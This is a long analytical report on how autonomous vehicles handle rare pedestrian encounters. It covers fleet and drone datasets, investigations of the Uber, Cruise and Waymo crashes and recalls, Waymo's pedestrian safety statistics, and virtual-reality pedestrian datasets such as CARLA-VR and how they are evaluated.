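Misses are much harder to count than false alarms. Waymo's reviewers checked only the miles that the filter selected. Anything it missed is somewhere in the other 6.38 million, so one mile in 3,000 is best read as a minimum. Even if the filter missed as many miles as it found, a reviewer sampling the rejected miles at random would need to watch about 3,000 of them to find one that it missed.

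Large AI models can search for scenes that are hard to describe with a rule about movement. Xu and colleagues used Google's Gemini to find scenes containing particular unusual objects, though someone still had to choose which objects to look for. They also had Gemini rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100. The most unusual tenth of Waymo's scenes averaged about 93. These ratings depend on Gemini's assessment of how strange a scene is, so they may be low for a scene in which a pedestrian hesitates for half a second.

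### Collecting more real encounters

The strongest alternative to simulation is to film places where unusual behaviour is common. The people and traffic are real, so there is no gap between simulated and actual behaviour.

For *VRUD*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) flew a drone 80 metres above two sites in a Shenzhen "urban village", a dense neighbourhood with little traffic supervision. Four hours of rush-hour video gave them 1,939 vehicle tracks and 11,479 tracks of pedestrians, cyclists and people on motorcycles and tricycles. They estimated how soon each vehicle and the people near it would meet if nobody changed speed or direction. With a threshold of 1.53 seconds, they extracted 4,002 scenes, about 1,000 per hour of video.

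The 4,002 encounters are a remarkable yield, but they can't all be assumed to be near misses, because the researchers based the threshold on the spread of values in their own most complex scenes, not on evidence about injuries. Passing within a second and a half of a car may be normal on a crowded street where everybody moves slowly.

*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) presents a dataset with more than 5,000 pedestrians, many of them away from signals and crosswalks. The car carrying the camera travelled at a median speed of 30 kilometres per hour, whereas the car in PIE is often standing still. Elayan and Kontar used fixed cameras to record their 23 hesitating pedestrians in Washington. Simulation research also draws on real recordings, and *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* starts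 from 336 interactions filmed by drone.

A drone can film over parked cars, so its footage is excellent for tracking people but doesn't show what a car's sensors would have detected. Faces are indistinct from 80 metres, which protects privacy but hides where people are looking. The Shenzhen dataset also puts all pedestrians in one category, without labelling children separately. Pedestrians at rush hour in Shenzhen may behave differently from those in a Phoenix suburb, and Wilson and colleagues caution that what a model learns about pedestrians in one city may not apply in another.

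Large fleets avoid several of these problems because they record from the AV itself, in the places where it will operate. If one mile in 3,000 is unusual, the roughly 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the three months to June 2026 include about 16,000 unusual ones. Many of those involve debris or construction work, but pedestrians are among the three largest categories in the dataset that Xu and colleagues released.

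So the shortage is largely one of public data. Waymo published 4,021 scenes from its long-tail search, and Ettinger and colleagues drew their earlier dataset from a collection "orders of magnitude larger". Waymo's raters could also see the map and the labelled movements of everyone on the road, but the public version omits both, along with the names of the cities. Outside researchers cannot tell from the public data how many miles of driving it took to record each kind of encounter, so they cannot estimate exposure.

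Waymo is also unusual in having so much driving data. A company with a few dozen test cars lacks examples of rare encounters, much as a university does. Even Waymo would have only a handful of examples of an event that occurs once in 50 million miles.

Even with real examples of rare scenes, a driving model may improve only slightly. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on their long-tail scenes, its score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10, based on how closely its planned path matched those that human raters preferred. The result covers all kinds of unusual scenes and a single, deliberately simple model, so it is weak evidence about pedestrian encounters in particular.

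### Encounters that nobody can stage

Some encounters that are rare in datasets are easy to stage. An actor dressed as a traffic officer can direct an AV on a closed road, and a wheelchair user can cross in front of a stationary car. Encounters are harder to stage when researchers want to study the danger itself. For example, testing how a person reacts to a car that fails to slow down requires driving a car at them without slowing down.

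Consent does not solve the problem of staging dangerous encounters with pedestrians, because volunteers who know what is coming can prepare for it, which changes their reaction. If they don't know, they haven't agreed to the risk. Using a slower car or a wider gap makes the experiment safer but also changes the encounter.

Children are the hardest pedestrians to study in experiments with real cars. A young child may not understand the risk well enough to agree to it, and a parent's permission does not make the car less dangerous. A child who runs into the road because an adult said "go" also behaves differently from one chasing a ball. Weng and colleagues gave the lack of data on children as a reason for using VR, which made their experiment much safer than one with a real car. However, they still excluded minors, along with people with physical disabilities, so their study produced no data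 on children.

Researchers who film children on an ordinary street do not create the danger themselves. JAAD labels pedestrians by age group, and a fleet may well record a child running into the road. But researchers have to wait for that to happen, and the car has to do everything it can to avoid the child, so the log contains only one child's response to one car braking as hard as it could.

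## What crashes and fleet records show

When a driverless car hits someone, investigators can sometimes obtain a second-by-second record of what the car detected and did, which outside researchers rarely see. Most of the cases below are familiar situations that the car handled badly. Someone could have simulated these in advance, unlike unforeseeable encounters, so it is worth knowing why testing missed them.

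### Tempe, March 2018

Elaine Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo test car operated by Uber hit her at 39 miles per hour. Uber's software was driving, and an employee in the driver's seat was responsible for taking over in an emergency.

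The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her consistently.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
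| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the neighbouring lane or staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as something that had just appeared and wasn't moving. When it kept a classification long enough to estimate a direction, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB noted that its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

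The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It had also programmed the car to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would only make one less severe. So 0.2 seconds before hitting the pedestrian, the car sounded an alert and started to plan a gentle slowdown.

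The car had enough time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, building up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, stopping from 45 miles per hour takes about 42 metres, and the car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the crash.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

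This encounter seems foreseeable, since people cross roads away from crosswalks everywhere, but road testing had given Uber little warning of it. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Most involved other vehicles running into the test cars, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

A virtual test could easily have included a person wheeling a bicycle across a road, but many simulations skip the sensors and give the planning software the position of an object already labeled as a pedestrian. Uber's software might well have passed such a test, because it could predict a mid-road crossing for somebody it consistently classified as a pedestrian. The simulation would have needed realistic sensor data, or at least realistic classification errors, to expose the fault.

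Volvo and Uber both simulated the crash afterwards. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software drove, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is generous for a crash at night. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg at 88 metres and braked in time. By then its engineers knew exactly which encounter the software had to handle, and they had changed it to allow for jaywalkers and to keep an object's history when its classification changed.

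### San Francisco, October 2023

A human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The robotaxi struck and dragged her, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, according to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026). *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (techyes, 2023) reports that the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet and that Cruise paused operations nationwide.

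In the recall it filed that November, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side-on collision. The car stopped but then tried to pull over out of traffic with the pedestrian underneath.

The first part of this sequence was about as hard to foresee as pedestrian crashes get, since few engineers would think of a person landing in the lane off the bonnet of another car. The second part was easier to foresee. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes but terrible after this one, so any car that has just hit something needs to check whether a person is trapped before it moves again.

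A simulator could reproduce the whole crash if it kept running after the collision. A search for collisions would normally stop at the first contact and record a failure, so it would never reach the dragging. The simulator would also need to model a person on the ground beside or under the car, and how much of that person the sensors could still detect, which is much harder than modelling someone walking.

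A similar crash has since happened in Dallas. In August 2026 a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). This doesn't imply that the Waymo was at fault, but it does suggest that a second impact with an AV should be tested, however unlikely it seemed in 2023.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

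A child running out from between stopped cars is practically the standard example of a dangerous pedestrian encounter. A Waymo hit a child this way near an elementary school at about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo, and ran between that vehicle and a large SUV into the road. The Waymo, which was empty and travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her with its front right. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

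Police said the child had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). NHTSA's first summary said she ran from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB later said the SUV was waiting in a queue at a stop sign. Anyone rebuilding the scene in a simulator would need to get this detail right.

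Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles per hour before contact. It also says that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

A model of this kind estimates when a driver would notice the child, how long they would take to react and how hard they would brake. The claimed benefit is large, because an impact at 14 miles per hour carries more than five times the energy of one at 6. But if both drivers start at 17 miles per hour and brake at 8 metres per second squared, that benefit comes from the human braking only about a quarter of a second later than the Waymo. A slightly different assumption about when the child became visible to a human could change the result considerably.

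The comparison also covers only reactions after the child appears, not the choice of speed beforehand. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the braking that slowed the Waymo from 17 miles per hour to 6 would have stopped a car travelling at just under 16 in the same distance. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone, where the limit rose to 25. The Waymo was well within the limit, but a driver who had kept to 15 for a few more seconds and braked at the same point would not have hit her.

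Peer review of a model does not cover the inputs Waymo used for this crash. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the initial speed of 17 miles per hour but gives neither an impact speed nor a comparison with a human driver. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. The 14-mile-per-hour figure does not settle that question, because a careful parent might have been driving at 10, ready to brake, while many other drivers would have been driving at 25.

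The figure remains Waymo's own estimate, though it is reasonable for what it measures. The federal investigators had not determined the cause when they published their account in March.

Virtual testing suits this encounter well. Engineers can rerun it with the car approaching at 10, 15 and 20 miles per hour, and with the girl leaving the gap slightly earlier or later, without needing a new kind of pedestrian behaviour. But someone has to decide how much the car should slow down near a school when it cannot see any child in the road.

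### School buses

A stopped school bus is an even more predictable place to find children crossing. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped when a bus displays its visual stop signals. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report of a Waymo passing a bus in Atlanta. Nobody had been hit, so a search of injury reports would not have found the case.

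Waymo issued a recall that December. Its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, or began to, and then drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had finished installing new software by mid-November, but most of the incidents occurred after that. In November 2026 NHTSA therefore opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

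NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

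A stopped bus is easy to simulate, and the car clearly passes the test if it doesn't move until the bus withdraws its signals. But a simulation of the car alone would not have included the mistake of 12 January. Testers would also have had to simulate a remote worker giving the wrong answer, then check whether the car should have followed that answer despite what its cameras showed.

Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of stop-arm violations that Austin's schools reported during the school year, according to School Bus Fleet. These counts don't show whether Waymos or people behave better, because nobody has published how often each met a stopped bus. In January, Waymo's safety chief said that none of the Waymo incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed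 by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). More recently, the company said it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later changes may have worked, but part of that period was the summer holiday.

### A disputed near miss

Near misses are harder to assess than crashes because there is often no official account. In late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell in a San Francisco crosswalk while walking with her father, Ben Fisher. Fisher says a Waymo began moving from a stop sign just as she stumbled, so he rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car. The car stopped about 13 feet away. Fisher believes his daughter could easily have died.

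Waymo disputes this, saying that its sensors had detected both pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. Maxwell reports both versions, along with Fisher's observation that the car appeared to signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, though Fisher did not wait to see whether it would stop.

A distance of 13 feet is consistent with either account. The car's log should show whether the car stopped before or after Fisher moved, but until someone outside Waymo examines the log, the incident is not good evidence of a failure or a success. If the car was still moving then, engineers could also simulate the encounter without Fisher stepping in, which would be too dangerous to try on the street.

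A toddler falling in a crosswalk is an ordinary event. It combines a small body with a sudden change of posture, each of which may be hard for a detector to handle, and a virtual test could include both.

### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Despite these incidents, Waymo's overall record with pedestrians is very good. Its cars had seven pedestrian-injury crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles, compared with an expected 93, a reduction of about 93 per cent. The reduction has been stable, with Waymo reporting 92 per cent fewer such crashes over its first 56.7 million miles and 93 per cent fewer over 220 million miles through March 2026 (Quartz, 2026). The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame.

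Seven crashes is a small count, statistically compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about three to 14 over the same distance. If the human benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction is therefore between roughly 84 and 97 per cent. The benchmark is also uncertain. Without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, the expected number falls to about 60, and seven crashes would still be some 88 per cent fewer. Errors in the benchmark could change the size of the reduction, but only a very large error would eliminate it.

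Waymo produces these figures itself. Its research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, according to Quartz, but neither is an independent replication of the analysis. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent.

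That study supports the general claim that Waymos crash less, but it covers all kinds of crashes and does not test the pedestrian figure. It is also older, using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin it was higher than the human rate, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes. An average over several cities can therefore hide poor performance in one of them.

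### Floods and traffic cones

Two recalls in 2026 show that a fleet with this record can still mishandle everyday situations. On 20 April an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

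The other recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned freeway construction zones. Six times in April, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced countermeasures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo had installed new software on all its driverless cars by 29 June, but given the school-bus recall, the update may not have solved the problem.

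None of these events involved a pedestrian, but people often work on foot in construction zones. Seven cars also made a similar mistake on the same day, which rarely happens with human drivers. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so one untested situation can cause trouble across a whole city at once.

Waymo could presumably have used its world model to simulate a flooded road and a row of cones, and perhaps it did. Neither recall filing mentions simulation. A failure on the road could mean that Waymo never ran the test, ran it unrealistically, or set the wrong standard for passing. In the flood, the car detected the hazard but made a bad decision, so more realistic simulated water would not have fixed the problem.

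The interim flood remedy also makes the fleet statistics harder to interpret. Keeping cars off dangerous roads is a sensible way to protect people, but it improves the safety record without making the software better at handling floods. The same would be true of pedestrians if a company avoided streets near schools at drop-off time.

Crash reports are a poor guide to how often a car fails because they leave out the times it succeeded. A Waymo could have stopped comfortably for a child running into the street thousands of times without prompting an investigation. The Santa Monica crash alone therefore cannot show how well Waymo handles such encounters.

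The fleet average can hide consistent failure in a rare kind of encounter. An encounter that occurs once in 50 million miles would have come up about five times in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The cars could have injured the pedestrian all five times, accounting for five of the seven injury crashes, and the overall reduction would still be 93 per cent.

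## Collecting pedestrian behaviour in virtual reality

In an empty classroom, a volunteer wearing a headset walks across a virtual street while a computer records the movement. Researchers can safely send the same virtual car at the same speed towards one person after another. This lets them repeat, every few minutes, an encounter that a fleet meets once in 50 million miles.

Virtual reality experiments produce a lot of data. Kalatian and Farooq (2021), in *A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles*, searched four public driving datasets for people crossing between intersections, away from traffic lights. They found 47 crossings in PIE, 55 possible ones in an early Waymo dataset and none in a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Their own headset experiment, at four sites in the Toronto area, produced 3,276 crossings by 180 people in five months.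 Because they had asked the volunteers to cross, the total doesn't measure how often people cross this way.

### What a headset adds

In some earlier studies, volunteers steered an on-screen figure with a keyboard or mouse. A key is either up or down, so the figure stands still or moves at a speed the programmer chose. In other experiments, volunteers pressed a button when they would have crossed. This recorded when they decided to cross, but not what they would have done next.

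A tracked headset records the position and direction of the wearer's head many times a second. Because the wearer has to walk, the recording captures their actual walking speed and any slow first step or pause in the road. Head direction shows when they checked for traffic. Mukoya and colleagues give the example of someone watching oncoming cars while waiting for a chance to jaywalk, which is hard to reproduce with a keyboard because it doesn't record where the person looks.

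Timing is the simplest thing to study with such recordings. In *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality*, Kalatian and Farooq (2020) found that the Toronto volunteers waited longer at the kerb when the cars were automated, the lanes were wider, the traffic was heavier or the view was limited.

The recordings also capture hesitation. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) had 51 people walk across a virtual shopping street, with no lanes or marked crossings, as small automated shuttles approached. In 537 usable trials, participants set off about 1.6 times per crossing and stepped backwards between 0.1 and 0.2 times, on average. They stepped back most often when two shuttles came five seconds apart, a gap that Li and colleagues think is long enough to make people want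 to cross but short enough to make them reconsider. The experiment therefore produced dozens of examples close to the case of a pedestrian who steps out and turns back. The researchers chose the gaps because they were ambiguous, so the averages don't indicate how often people step back on real streets.

Knowing where people look also helps a model predict where they will walk, but only slightly. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of model with and without this information and measured how far each prediction was from the person's actual position two seconds later. The average error was 23.90 centimetres with only the person's movement and the distance to the shuttles, 23.19 with head direction added, and 22.95 with eye direction added instead. The difference between using eye direction and head direction is small enough that it may be due to chance.

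The headset affects these measurements. Li and colleagues note that its restricted field of view makes people move their eyes less than they would outdoors. In the study by Weng and colleagues, some volunteers said they turned their heads more to make up for the missing side vision, while others said they turned them less because of the headset's weight.

### Earlier systems

Hartmann, Viehweger and colleagues (2017), in *Pedestrian in the Loop*, proposed combining a headset, full-body motion capture and a vehicle's own planning software in one test. They argued that a virtual street would let researchers run controlled experiments and change one feature of an encounter at a time, whereas on real streets researchers can mostly only observe pedestrians. They did not try the idea out.

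*Introducing nuReality™* (2021), from Motional, the driverless-car company behind nuScenes, announced a free set of virtual street scenes for other researchers to use. The set has ten animations of approaching cars, some with a driver and some without. Motional used them to study how a driverless car can signal that it is stopping, for example by dipping its nose or lighting a strip in the windscreen. Several volunteers swore or gestured at cars that did not stop for them. The release did not include a dataset of how people walked through the scenes.

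A group at the University of Alcalá in Spain put live pedestrians into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many AV researchers use. *Insertion of real agents behaviors in CARLA autonomous driving simulator* (2022) was the first paper to describe their system. *Realistic pedestrian behaviour in the CARLA simulator using VR and mocap* (Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version, which tracked the whole body with 17 motion sensors and was tried with 18 volunteers.

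Simulating the car's cameras, radar and lidar slowed the scene to two frames a second, far too slow for anyone to walk around in. The researchers therefore turned the sensors off, recorded the volunteer at about 18 frames a second, and replayed the scene with the sensors on. Engineers can use the replay to check whether a car's software detects a real person's posture and movements. But this part of the test is open-loop, because the person in the replay can't react to the car.

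### How JaywalkerVR works

At Carnegie Mellon University, Mukoya and colleagues also built JaywalkerVR on CARLA. It needs a clear room of about 12 by 6 metres. Four base stations, one in each corner, track the headset over distances of up to about 10 metres. The headset is wireless, so the volunteer has no cable to trip over.

Software passes the headset's position and angle to CARLA, which moves a virtual pedestrian, or avatar, to match. The volunteer sees the scene through a virtual camera in the avatar's head. At the start of each scene, the researchers line up the avatar's starting point with where the volunteer is standing.

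The avatar copies only some of the volunteer's movements. JaywalkerVR turns the avatar's whole body to match the direction of the headset, so when a volunteer glances over one shoulder, the avatar's hips and feet turn too. The legs follow a standard walking animation that speeds up or slows down with the volunteer. Weng and colleagues, who studied the same system, placed eight cameras along the sides of the room to work out the volunteer's body pose later.

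CARLA's autopilot drives most of the cars along routes that the researchers set, and by default it stops when it detects a pedestrian. However, some of Weng and colleagues' volunteers complained that the cars did not yield to them. People who learn that the cars won't stop will probably wait for larger gaps, which would affect the data.

The researchers designed four scenarios:

- **Jaywalk:** the volunteer crosses a two-lane road towards a bus stop, with cars coming from both directions.
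- **Parked Cars:** the volunteer walks along the edge of the road and around parked cars, while traffic approaches from behind.
- **4-Way Stop:** the volunteer uses a crosswalk at an intersection where cars arrive from four directions.
- **Parking Lot Entrance:** the volunteer walks across the entrance while cars go in and out. A person with a steering wheel drives these cars, because CARLA could not plan the route.

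Eighty people took part, and the resulting dataset, CARLA-VR, has 572 scenes lasting 10 to 30 seconds each. It gives the position, rotation, velocity, acceleration, type and size of each car and pedestrian. Mukoya and colleagues recorded 20 frames per second but report only 12,702 frames, which would be about one second per scene. The total makes sense if they counted frames after reducing the data to two frames per second for training. In that case, CARLA-VR lasts about an hour and three-quarters, roughly a third as long as nuScenes.

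Two of the four scenarios, the four-way stop and the parking entrance, are ordinary parts of walking in a city. In none of the four scenarios are volunteers told to dash out from between parked cars, stop in the middle of the road or turn back, so these behaviours appear only if a volunteer happens to do them.

Running is especially hard to study in a small room. *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019) used 2,463 crossings from the Toronto laboratory's virtual-reality platform to develop a braking system for AVs. The experimenters banned running in case volunteers hit something or tripped over the wires. JaywalkerVR has no wires, but participants who run could still hit a wall.

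### The training experiment

Mukoya and colleagues then tested whether their virtual recordings could help a model predict movement on real streets. They used AgentFormer, an existing trajectory-prediction model. It takes each road user's recent path and facing direction, along with an overhead picture of the street, and produces ten possible futures.

They trained one version on nuScenes alone and made another by training that model further on CARLA-VR. They compared the two on ordinary nuScenes scenes, the virtual scenes, and real nuScenes scenes resembling the four scenarios. To find these interactive scenes, they followed Kalatian and Farooq's method, which searches for pedestrians who pass from one side of the car to the other, within 50 metres and at a fairly steep angle to its path.

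Average displacement error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the whole forecast. If a prediction is off by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres at three successive moments, the error is 1 metre. Final displacement error uses only the last moment. Both measures use only the best of the ten predicted futures. The predicted collision rate is how often the model's forecasts put two road users in the same place at the same time. It is a check on whether the forecasts are plausible and does not count crashes by real or simulated cars.

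| Test scenes | Average displacement error | Final displacement error | Predicted collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, interactive | 1.271 to 1.135 m (−10.7%) | 2.829 to 2.464 m (−12.9%) | 0.317 to 0.302 (−4.9%) |
| Real, ordinary | 1.230 to 1.441 m (+17.1%) | 2.718 to 3.109 m (+14.4%) | 0.128 to 0.119 (−7.0%) |
| Virtual | 1.140 to 0.932 m (−18.3%) | 2.724 to 2.149 m (−21.1%) | 0.327 to 0.286 (−12.6%) |

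The improvement on real interactive scenes is the most valuable result, because it suggests that something the model learned from virtual streets carried over to real ones. Kalatian and Farooq had also tried their model on real crossings from PIE, but they retrained it on PIE first, so their experiment did not test whether virtual training alone carries over. The improvement on virtual scenes is less informative, since the model had trained on the same kind of data, and Mukoya and colleagues don't say whether they kept the virtual test scenes separate from the training data.

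The later training also made predictions worse on ordinary streets. A neural network often loses some of what it has learned when it trains further on a different kind of example. Mixing in ordinary scenes might have limited the decline, but Mukoya and colleagues don't report trying this. They argue that the interactive scenes matter more, because most of nuScenes is common or simple driving.

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much more errors matter in interactive scenes than in ordinary ones. If an error counts equally everywhere, the training lowers the average error only when interactive scenes make up more than about 61 per cent of the total. In nuScenes, Kalatian and Farooq's filter kept 200 of 8,143 pedestrians, or 2.5 per cent. At that share, an error in an interactive scene would have to matter about 60 times as much as one in an ordinary scene. The calculation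 is rough, but a ratio of 60 isn't absurd, because many of the other pedestrians are on the pavement or behind the car.

On ordinary scenes, the predicted collision rate fell even though the predictions became less accurate. This may be because the model learned to predict more avoidance than really happens. Mukoya and colleagues show an example in which the original model predicts that a pedestrian will walk into a car, while the retrained one correctly predicts that the pedestrian will give way. Predicting this too often could be dangerous, because the car may keep going when a pedestrian doesn't wait. The published results can't show whether the model does this, because they combine pedestrians and vehicles in a single score.

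### Whether human behaviour explains the gain

Mukoya and colleagues credit the improvement to the realism of their data. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compares a model that had extra training with one that had none. It didn't include a third model given the same amount of data from CARLA's scripted pedestrians.

The extra scenes contain many more close encounters between pedestrians and cars than most of nuScenes does, and they also contain human decisions about when to walk. A model might learn from scripted pedestrians that people and cars avoid each other at crossings, in which case the headsets and the 80 volunteers contributed little to the result.

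A better experiment would run scripted pedestrians through the same four scenarios to produce another 572 scenes, then train a copy of the model on them. If the version trained on human movements still did better on real streets, the difference could reasonably be attributed to human behaviour. Another copy, trained on an equal number of real interactive scenes, would show how close virtual data comes to real data. Li and colleagues made a matched comparison like this to test the value of head and eye direction, and found improvements of only 3 or 4 per cent.

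The size of the test is another reason for caution. Mukoya and colleagues don't say how many interactive scenes they found. If they applied Kalatian and Farooq's filter unchanged, they had about 200 pedestrians at most, some of them in car parks or private driveways. If the collision rate counted each pedestrian once, the fall from 0.317 to 0.302 would amount to three cases. The paper gives no margins of error and reports no repeated training runs, so the fall could well be chance, though the change in displacement error is larger and seems less likely to be.

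The experiment also made limited use of what the headset captures. It used two frames a second, so a half-second hesitation takes up a single frame. In CARLA-VR, an avatar faces the way the volunteer's head is pointing, whereas nuScenes gives the orientation of a box around the body. The model received both as the same kind of input, so a glance to the left in the virtual data may have looked like a whole body turning left.

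Even a properly controlled gain in prediction accuracy would not be enough to validate safety. The average improvement on interactive scenes was 14 centimetres, which a pedestrian covers in about a tenth of a second. The average can also improve while the model still fails in rare cases, such as a pedestrian who turns back. The scores are also based on the best of ten predictions, chosen afterwards, whereas a car has to act before it knows which prediction is right.

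To estimate safety, engineers would have to run closed-loop tests of a complete driving system and weight each encounter by how often it occurs in real traffic. CARLA-VR can't provide that frequency because the researchers asked the volunteers to jaywalk, although the volunteers chose when to cross.

### Newer datasets

Later projects have improved on parts of the method Mukoya and colleagues published in 2024. Crosato, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *A Virtual Reality Framework for Human-Driver Interaction Research*, put a pedestrian in a headset and a driver at a steering wheel into the same virtual street, so that each could react to the other. JaywalkerVR had done this only at the parking entrance.

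*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* used a similar arrangement, but mainly to study the driver. Thirty-three people drove through virtual roadworks, producing 1,183 recorded passes. At one of the three types of site, a person in a headset played a worker putting out traffic cones and responded to the driver live, while the other two used prerecorded animations of workers. Only three students played the live worker, so the dataset has far more variety in driving than in behaviour on foot.

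Motion capture can supply realistic pedestrian movement without a live volunteer in every test. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) added 4,730 human movements from motion-capture recordings and videos to CARLA. Driving software that had almost no collisions on CARLA's standard test had up to 7.43 per kilometre on the new one, and braked unnecessarily in up to a third of cases. As with JaywalkerVR, the cause of the difference is unclear. The new test may be harder because the pedestrians move like people, or because they get in the way more often.

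Other researchers have repeated the same virtual experiment in different countries. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) used the Alcalá system in Spain and Australia. In the largest recent comparison, *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026) analysed crossings by 109 people in Toronto and 249 in Newcastle, England. Each volunteer completed 12 to 24 one-minute sessions on a two-lane road, with different weather, traffic and types of vehicle.

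For each session, Al-Haideri and colleagues identified the moment when the pedestrian and a vehicle came closest to a conflict, and measured the time separating them and how quickly the gap was closing. They then sorted the sessions statistically into groups, from cautious to risky. In Newcastle, 43 per cent of the sessions with only AVs fell into the two riskiest groups, compared with 28 per cent of those with only human-driven cars. In Toronto the figures were 23 and 22 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A second measure of conflict showed a similar contrast between the cities.

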